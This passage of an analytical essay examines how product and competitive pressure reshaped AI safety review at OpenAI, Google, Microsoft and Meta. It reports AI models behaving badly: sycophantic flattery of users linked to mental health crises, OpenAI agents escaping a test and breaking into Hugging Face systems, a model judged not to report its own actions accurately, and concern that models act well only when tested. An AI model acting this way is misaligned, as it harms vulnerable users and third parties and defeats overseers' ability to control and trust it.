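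Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes two OpenAI employees who gave other explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the standing instructions that accompanied the update. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both explanations could be true alongside the official account. OpenAI did change the standing instructions late on the Sunday after the launch, and it says this removed much of the harm before the full rollback.

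Georgetown Law reasonably concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline forced the decision. Another two weeks of testing would probably have left testers with the same unease unless someone had used the time to build a test for flattery. The problem is closer to the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay, in which goals that managers can measure crowd out goals they can't. OpenAI could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits, but it had no measure of flattery.

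OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try an early version before launch, and give more weight to its experts' impressions. Most importantly, it committed to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the evidence was hard to quantify and user trials looked good. It hadn't announced this launch in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it afterwards decided that no launch was too small to take seriously.

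The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, which was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. It didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and they can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI was poorly placed to find out, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

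In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media tested it and found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

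### Usage targets and code reds

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that his decision to hire a firm to measure usage in early 2023 was controversial. Researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it would matter if anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. This is some of the clearest evidence that turning research into products can change what a company rewards, and it comes from an executive who favoured the change.

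Wong replies that OpenAI wants "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This is probably true for most people, since people don't usually go back to a tool that gives bad answers. But return visits also rise when a lonely person can't stop talking to it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. Either way, OpenAI can't tell from the number of return visits whether a user is satisfied or in trouble.

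In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees who had access to the message, he wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal puts the staff responsible for safeguards in an awkward position if those safeguards are what users dislike, even though it doesn't require anyone to make the chatbot less safe.

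In December, soon after Google released a strong new model, Altman went further and declared a code red. According to press reports about his memo, he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged employees to move temporarily to the ChatGPT effort, and the people in charge of improving it had to join a daily call.

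Altman later described code reds as fairly routine. He said that there had been one earlier in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model, and that he expected one or two a year. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told reporters that the code red was a way to set priorities, and that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that month, had been in development for many months.

The effect on safety review is unclear. The reports don't mention anyone moving safety staff or cancelling tests, and postponing several other products could have left reviewers with less to check. But the remaining projects had the whole company's attention and a daily call about their progress. If OpenAI has a code red or two every year, its safety review process needs to work during them.

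OpenAI hasn't always put usage first. It planned to retire GPT-4o completely on 13 February 2026 despite protests from devoted users, some of whom objected that its replacement felt cold. The decision took some resolve, but it affected very little of OpenAI's traffic, since only 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day (Fortune, 2026).

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Journalists later reported that the team never received that share.

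The wording makes the promise smaller than it sounds. If a company triples its computing power every year, 20% of what it had at the start is less than 1% of what it has three years later. The four-year term also makes it hard to say when OpenAI broke the promise, because it could have provided most of the chips towards the end. The team lasted less than a year. A promise of computing power is only useful if the people who need it can check how much they are getting and complain to someone who can overrule the product teams.

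Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week GPT-4o came out. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement: "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He led the team and knew what it had asked for, so he is a strong witness on that point, but a weaker one on whether OpenAI tested its products properly, which was other people's job. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had given up a very good job to make these criticisms.

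Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer answer saying it was fine if meeting their safety standard delayed a release. Days earlier, their preparedness team had rushed through its tests of GPT-4o in a week.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, which gave him a close view of how launches and safety review fit together. On 3 October he explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

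Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and thought they tried to make good choices. But he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a heated but detailed article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that Robinson couldn't recall a single colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. He wrote that staff seldom had a chance to consider major changes because they were always sprinting. This resembles Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, where people under pressure stop improving how they work.

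In Robinson's main example, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm without shutting the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand. These details support his criticism better than any general remark about culture because other people can check them, but they don't show that a launch date caused either failure.

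The Chinese article also links the resignation to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over an alleged leak. There is no good evidence for this link. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report, notes that TechCrunch did not mention one.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," the spokesperson said, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

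OpenAI could point to its decision in late September to cancel the October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within the limits people set and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards, as The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about its rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

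OpenAI's decision to cancel a major launch is the best evidence in its favour. In May 2025 its tests for deception could not normally stop a launch, and the company promised to change that. Sixteen months later it cancelled this one partly because the model didn't report its actions accurately, while the company was losing a great deal of money. So the review does affect launches. But the cancellation came after embarrassing incidents, when regulators and journalists were watching closely and another rogue model would have been very damaging. Cancelling a launch in a quiet year would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's rules for releases in 2026 will matter more than any one decision, because they determine who can stop the next model.

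### The argument over iterative deployment

Robinson's deeper objection is to iterative deployment, the policy of learning from each release. OpenAI defends the policy first by pointing to the limits of testing. In its account of the sycophantic update, it concedes that tests before launch will never catch everything, and says that public use helps it spot subtle problems and learn what matters to people. For example, far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and OpenAI hadn't made this a focus of its safety work. A laboratory could have tested how the model gave such advice, but would have struggled to predict how many people would want it.

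OpenAI could learn a lot about rare harms from a limited trial, provided that it looked for distress as well as thumbs-up ratings. After GPT-5 came out, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. A test with 1,000 volunteers has about an even chance of including no such users, but a trial on just 1% of OpenAI's users would include about 5,600.

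Releasing models in small steps should also keep mistakes small. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in about a day and used what it had learned to write new tests and train a safer model. The company has argued for years that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adjust. A laboratory that kept all its work private might one day release something far more powerful into a world with no experience of it. Paying customers also fund the research, including safety research.

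In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff were already debating whether Replika, an AI companion app that used the company's technology, was dangerous for vulnerable people. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Iterative deployment is a poor excuse for releasing a product with a fault that employees have already described in a memo. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights goes further, arguing that companies should ideally withdraw existing products whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce, though on a strict reading few chatbots could stay on the market.

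Robinson accepts that trial and error made OpenAI successful. But he wrote that waiting for problems and then improving the safeguards, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. For example, if OpenAI learned enough from each generation of models to make the next fail 20% less often, but each failure did 50% more damage, the expected damage from a release would grow by 20% every generation. After five generations it would be about two and a half times as high, even though the company could truthfully report that its models were failing less and less often.

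These percentages are invented, and the damage would be smaller if capabilities grew more slowly or the company learned faster. The argument depends on what kind of failure is likely. Trial and error works well when people notice a fault quickly, the company can undo it, and the damage in the meantime is bearable. Users spotted HH's flattery within hours, and OpenAI could restore an older version. GG's milder flattery was harder to see, and GG remained the standard for months. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is worse still, because switching off the agent wouldn't undo the break-in.

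The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, before any launch. Delaying releases would not have prevented it, and might have led OpenAI to test powerful agents more out of public view. The incident is better evidence for stronger controls inside the laboratory than for longer testing periods.

OpenAI and Robinson are closer in principle than the essay's title suggests. OpenAI says it tests extensively before launch for known severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and learns about subtler matters, such as tone, from how people use its products. Robinson doubts that the company is careful enough with the severe dangers. He wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but that other people do.

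That is more convincing for some of OpenAI's problems than for others. A nuclear plant safety engineer would know what to do about an alarm that doesn't shut anything down, but would have no special insight into whether a model behaves well only because its input looks like a test. Robinson seems to recognise this, since he also wants researchers to develop a new science of making models act safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much stronger ones. Nobody knows how long that would take, and he thinks the pressure to develop it will have to come from outside the companies.

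## Google, Microsoft and Meta: research laboratories redirected to products

Google, Microsoft and Meta had huge product businesses long before ChatGPT, as well as research laboratories where people could spend years on ideas that might never make money. Each also had staff who checked AI products for harm. OpenAI built a business around its research, while these three companies redirected existing laboratories and review teams to a new goal, so outsiders can compare how they worked before and after the change. The comparison is imperfect because all three were also cutting thousands of jobs when the race began.

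### Google's code red and the launch of Bard

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Google also had two AI laboratories, which did their research separately, according to Euronext. Jeff Dean had co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, and Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind from London, where it stayed after Google bought it for about $650 million. In late 2022, Google declared a code red because it feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

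In January 2023 The New York Times described a slide presentation about Google's response. The company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Through a fast-track route called the Green Lane, it would push the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. It would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, which suggests that leaders expected to release some products they would previously have held back. Faster review alone would not suggest this, because a company can speed up review harmlessly by hiring more reviewers or dropping pointless forms.

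Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, that March. The New York Times later reported that two of the company's AI reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, removed the reviewers' recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the document.

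Bloomberg found that other employees who tried Bard before its release were similarly alarmed. One said that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another said that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. A third asked the company not to launch it.

If Gennai's account is right, Google's reviewers could describe a danger but not recommend a delay, which seriously limited their review. Google said in its defence that it had released Bard as a limited experiment, with warnings, because of these debates. That was a reasonable precaution for a chatbot that could only produce text and that few pilots would consult about landing, but Google's staff already knew about these faults.

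### One laboratory for Google

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis told employees that the merger would help the company build more capable AI "more safely and responsibly". In his note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis announced that Eli Collins would be the merged laboratory's vice president of product and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, would lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research.

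A year later Google moved the remaining teams that built large models into Google DeepMind. Google Research, its other research organisation, would work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Pichai explained in *Building for our AI future* that model building uses an enormous amount of computing power, so Google wanted it in one place, and that product teams wanted a single place to go for models.

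Google also moved its responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to be nearer to the people building the models, and moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group. Pichai said this would make it clearer who was accountable. The company was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming.

These changes could have improved review. Ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had better experiences when they saw a product early, which is more likely when reviewers work beside the model builders. But those reviewers may also share a boss with the people trying to launch the product. Pichai didn't state in his note how many reviewers there were before and after the move, or whether they could appeal to someone outside the laboratory, so it's hard to tell which effect was larger.

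In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, Google's main chatbot, also joined Google DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* said this would get new models into the app faster and improve feedback between the two groups. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, a new job leading the development of AI-powered products. Kavukcuoglu now had senior roles in both research and products.

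Hassabis thinks the merger worked. He said in a podcast interview, summarised in *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*, that Google had caught up with its rivals by pooling its people and computing power and working at the pace of a start-up. Pooling computing power would be a good reason to merge even if Google had no rivals. Two laboratories that each have half the chips can't train as large a model as one laboratory with all of them, and they may repeat each other's experiments.

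### Brin's memo and the new rules on papers

Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned from retirement to work on AI, sent a memo to the Gemini researchers in February 2025. The New York Times reported that he recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. CNBC's 2025 report *AI research takes a backseat to profits* also quotes the memo, in which Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had to test ideas more quickly.

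Brin also complained that Google "can't keep building nanny products", which he said were "overrun with filters and punts". A chatbot punts when it avoids answering a question. The Verge read this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails, and noted that Brin's only formal role at Google was his seat on the board. He may instead have meant that Gemini refused too many harmless requests, a fault that a good review should find. But engineers can't tell from the memo which filters he thought were worth keeping, and a co-founder's opinion is influential whatever his job title. Google told CNBC that it had always been committed to developing AI responsibly.

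In August 2026, a DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time", and said that people burned out when managers told them it was always crunch time. Unlike a memo, this account is evidence of the hours people worked. But Nolan spoke to only three current employees and one former one, so the reporting shows that the expectation had reached some teams but not how many. Google responded that the field was intensely competitive and that some of its researchers had publicly said how excited they were about their work.

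Google slowed the publication of research papers while it was trying to release products faster. According to CNBC, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Hassabis had introduced stricter vetting of research papers. The Financial Times also said that generative AI papers Google considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. One employee told the newspaper that Google had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. The employee said Google had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, in case OpenAI took it as an attack.

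Google had an understandable commercial reason to delay papers, because it had published the transformer and a competitor then used it to build the world's most popular chatbot. A delay can also serve safety, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Blocking a paper because it makes the company's own model look unsafe is much harder to defend, since outside researchers and customers lose a chance to check the company's claims. But the allegation that Google did this comes from one unnamed employee.

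Google had fought with its researchers over publishing well before ChatGPT's release. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left during a dispute about a paper that criticised large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Several other leaders of the department left afterwards. Competition with ChatGPT therefore can't fully explain Google's wish to control its researchers' papers.

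### Google DeepMind in late 2026

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini models, research on the most advanced AI, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which Hassabis called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google".

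Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change reduced the laboratory's independence and moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this, saying the laboratory would keep separate leadership and its freedom in research. Both may be partly right, because a laboratory can choose its own research projects while someone else sets its launch dates. Dean left the same day to co-found a company that will try to automate scientific research. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

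Google DeepMind's website still says that the laboratory researches and builds safe AI and is "committed to solving intelligence, to advance science". The site's menu lists models people can use, for tasks such as making images, controlling robots and writing music, before research breakthroughs. 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title calls DeepMind an AI product factory, discusses a list of a few weeks' releases that included models for deep reasoning and everyday programming, a service for running AI agents, speech tools, a video editor and new documentation for developers.

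Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to ship it the following month, but the model was still unreleased in August, when a spokesperson said it was being tested. The delay is not good evidence of a strong safety review, because the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed it on the company working on the model's coding ability too late.

Google then released four versions of Gemini 4 in about 50 days, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The pressure to release them was partly financial. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026. In October, this plan had frightened investors so much that the company lost almost $500 billion of its market value in a day. DeepMind's executives hoped the new models would win back users and raise revenue.

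In an interview reported by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. He also said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely. If he is right, a company can release models more often without asking anyone to work longer. But its reviewers will have more models to check, and they will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work about as much as it speeds up development. Four versions of one model probably share many faults, so testing the fourth should take less time than testing the first. Nobody outside Google knows how much time its testers had for each version.

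### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft, where someone recorded a meeting about cuts to the company's ethics and society team. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. Microsoft reorganised it in October 2022, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the decision to the team at the meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio for its article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

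Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, into customers' hands "at a very high speed". Because of that, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's harmful effects on society had been significant. Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same". He promised that the team was evolving, not disappearing, and that more of its work would happen inside product teams.

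About five months later, on 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

Executives rarely name product pressure so plainly as the reason for cutting a review team, and this one had no obvious motive to invent it, since blaming the budget would have been less embarrassing. Microsoft's leaders had early access to OpenAI's models and saw a chance to get ahead. They weren't panicking about a rival's success, because the reorganisation came before ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022. When Microsoft later added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. In models of racing, haste usually comes from the fear of falling behind, but a large enough prize can have the same effect on a company that is in front.

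A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, was the main author of Microsoft's rules, and the ethics and society team showed designers how to apply them. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and not see how they applied to their work. The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt someone.

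In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions, the team warned that a user could type an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, and get an image almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It proposed blocking the use of living artists' names and setting up a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but the team evidently couldn't insist on the ones it wanted. In the memo, the team based its case largely on the damage the tool could do to Microsoft's brand, much as the ethics workers in the interview studies learned to do.

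Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI. The office sets "the company-wide rules for responsible AI", according to the company's description quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft lays off team responsible for AI ethics*. *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit* adds that Microsoft also kept teams that advise senior leaders on responsible AI and help put its tools into Microsoft's cloud services.

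Microsoft's main reply was that it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles over the previous six years, both in the office and in product teams. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reports that the company presented this as the reason it could manage without the central team. The increase may be true, but the number could still have fallen in the last year of that period. It may also include product managers for whom ethics is one of many duties. Microsoft would have made a stronger case by saying how many people spent most of their time on this work in 2020 and in 2023.

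The closure removed people who spotted problems early but left the formal rules in place. None of this shows that Microsoft's products became more dangerous. Later testimony that GPT-4 reached users in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it raises some doubt about how reliably companies follow formal rules when rushed, although accounts of the episode differ.

### Meta's research laboratory

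Meta's laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), began in 2013 under Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers. Small teams there could pursue ideas that might fail. Current and former employees told CNBC that this later changed.

Meta's shift toward products began with cost cuts. Starting in late 2022, the company laid off 21,000 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called 2023 the "year of efficiency". Several former employees said that, as part of the savings, managers told researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, to work more closely with product teams. ChatGPT had meanwhile surprised Meta, and the company focused on Llama, its family of language models. Executives had less patience for projects far from the main business, such as FAIR's research on using AI to improve drug treatments.

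From 2024 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, oversaw FAIR to bring it closer to the group that built Llama and Meta's chatbot. That group took computing power and people from FAIR, and many other researchers left to join rivals or start companies. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR since 2023, announced her departure in April 2025. Former employees saw her departure as confirming Meta's turn from research to products. Pineau said support for exploratory research remained strong and the time was right for her to leave. A Meta spokesperson said the company's commitment to FAIR was unchanged, and Meta hired Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, to run it.

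Meta then reorganised again. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs there, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Meta's reasons were to reduce bureaucracy and work faster, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division* (2025). Wang told staff that with fewer people, each decision would need fewer conversations and each person would be more "load-bearing", according to LatestLY's *Meta AI Layoffs 2025*.

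Wang may have had a point, since an overstaffed company can make worse decisions because nobody knows who is in charge. But safety review consists largely of extra conversations before a decision. The memo was about Meta's AI division in general and doesn't show that Wang wanted less review. Still, his case for fewer conversations could be used against a tester who asks for another week.

LeCun announced the following month that he would leave to start a company. His reasons seem to have been at least partly scientific. Meta had invested heavily in language models, but he had argued for years that they would never reach human intelligence by themselves, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Such a disagreement may well lead a laboratory's most famous scientist to leave, even without pressure to release products quickly.

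FAIR was a research laboratory, not a review team, so its decline is weak evidence about safety. Some former employees worried mainly that Meta would make fewer discoveries and end up following other companies. CNBC quotes James White of CalypsoAI, who said newer models were easier to trick into helping with harmful requests. His firm audits models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others, so he has seen many models from the outside, but it also sells security checks and could benefit from such warnings.

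### Meta's automated risk review

Meta's review of product risks changed in a different way. Since 2012, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, has required the company to review product updates for privacy. Michel Protti, the Meta executive in charge of risk and compliance reviews, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company carries out tens of thousands of them a year. The reviews cover any new product or feature, from a photo setting to a chatbot, and are separate from tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

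In May 2025 NPR reported that internal documents showed a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) summarises NPR's findings. Until then, people had done almost all of the reviews, and a team needed their approval to release an update. Under the plan, the automated system would also assess sensitive matters such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta told Burleigh that it used technology for "low-risk decisions" and kept human experts for new or complicated ones.

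Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. But he confirmed that a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" listing the risks it had to deal with before launch. According to Sherman, people write the rules in advance and the system applies them, for example to check that a product deletes data on time. Anything the system flags, or has no rule for, goes to a person.

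Sherman and NPR disagree less than they seem to. Software decides whether a particular product meets rules set by people at Meta, but it is unclear whether an expert looks at every product. Protti wrote in March 2026 that AI usually does a "first pass" and experts check its accuracy, but also that the goal was a culture in which "manual processes are the fallback". The stated goal suggests that experts won't examine every case closely.

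Automation could improve review. Suppose Meta's experts divide their time evenly among 20,000 reviews a year and software takes over 90% of them. The experts can then spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 2,000, or five times as long if Meta also halves the number of experts. Katie Harbath, a former policy director at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can do only a limited amount of work in a given time. She added that people must check the systems, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

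The gain depends on whether the software sends the right cases to the experts. If 200 of the 20,000 products have a serious problem and the software misses a tenth of those, 20 could reach the public each year without close examination. Human reviewers miss problems too, so the useful figure would be the difference between the two error rates, which Meta hasn't published. The questionnaire is a weak point because the product team fills it in and has a launch date to meet, so they may describe a doubtful feature as routine without lying outright. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some automation was sensible but told NPR that the quality of review would suffer if the company pushed it too far.

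Consistent rules also help only if they are good, because a perfectly reliable system would apply bad rules every time. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy group EPIC, points out that Meta changed its chatbots' rules on sexual conversations with children only after journalists had reported on the old rules.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, citing automation, although Sherman had said that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. The New York Times put the number of jobs cut at more than 100, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Protti told staff that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had produced more accurate and reliable results. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports his explanation that technology could now handle routine work.

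Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says that more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy at Meta and that the company has spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. A hundred jobs would be about 3% of that group, if all of them came from it, so the cut is too small to show that Meta abandoned review.

The Information reported in February 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay product launches, according to eMarketer. This report drew less notice but may matter more, because experts can do little about a fault if the launch will go ahead anyway, however long they have to study the product. eMarketer also notes that the changes wouldn't apply to risk assessment in the European Union, where the law requires more oversight by the company. This exception fits Frimpong's expectation that reviewers' influence will rise and fall with regulation and public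 attention as well as competition.

### What recurs, and what explains it

| | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Merged two laboratories and added product teams | Relied on OpenAI's models for its new products | Tied its laboratory to product teams, then moved people and chips away from it |
| Reviewers | Moved some to the model builders and others to a central team | Shrank one central team, then closed it | Cut more than 100 risk jobs |
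| Method of review | Fast track in 2023, standard launch requirements from 2024 | Central rules, with more of the work in product teams | Automated first pass, with experts for harder cases |

Most commonly, reviewers or their duties moved closer to the people who build and launch products. Google and Microsoft both did this deliberately and defended it in similar terms. Meta's questionnaire has a similar effect because the product team now gives the first account of its own risks. All three companies can argue that this arrangement finds problems sooner. It is riskier where reviewers have nobody outside the product team to turn to, and the companies haven't described how that varies.

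The companies differ most in what they did with their research. Google made its laboratory the centre of its AI business and gave the scientists in charge control over products, while at Meta the product side gained control over the scientists. Microsoft could get its most important models from OpenAI, so its leaders could hurry without redirecting a laboratory of their own. The pressure fell instead on the people who brought OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers.

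Cost-cutting explains some of this better than product pressure does. Meta's first instructions to FAIR were part of a savings programme, and its layoffs began before ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft closed the ethics and society team during layoffs of 10,000 people, so budget cuts may have determined the timing. But those layoffs affected less than 5% of Microsoft's employees, and the team had already lost about three-quarters of its members in October, which Montgomery attributed to product pressure in a recording. Google's reorganisations are the hardest to explain as cost-cutting, because Google was spending more on AI every year.

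A change in research priorities explains the merger of Brain and DeepMind, and much of what happened at FAIR, better than pressure to make products does. Once researchers believed that very large models worked best, it made sense to put the chips and the people in one place, and many small projects lost resources. A university with the same budget and no customers might have done something similar. But that belief owed a lot to ChatGPT's commercial success, so the two explanations overlap.

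Pressure to release products remains the best explanation for Google's Green Lane, Brin's complaints about filters and Microsoft's first cut to its ethics team. In each case, leaders or internal documents cited speed as a reason.

Google may have the records to show whether competition in particular weakens review, because it has recently been both ahead of its rivals and behind them. Its Gemini 3 model beat every rival in late 2025, but by the following summer Google had fallen behind several of them. It could compare how much time its testers had in each period, and how often they won an argument about a launch.

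## Anthropic: a company founded on safety under commercial pressure

If a safety mission can protect safety review from commercial pressure, it should do so at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021 because they wanted to prioritize safety more clearly than OpenAI did, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). They always meant to compete in the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, describes their plan as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and rivals have to compete with it on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit".

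Anthropic's plan only works if the company sells some of the best models in the world, so the plan involved production pressure from the start. Some staff have described working 90-hour weeks.

### Who controls the company

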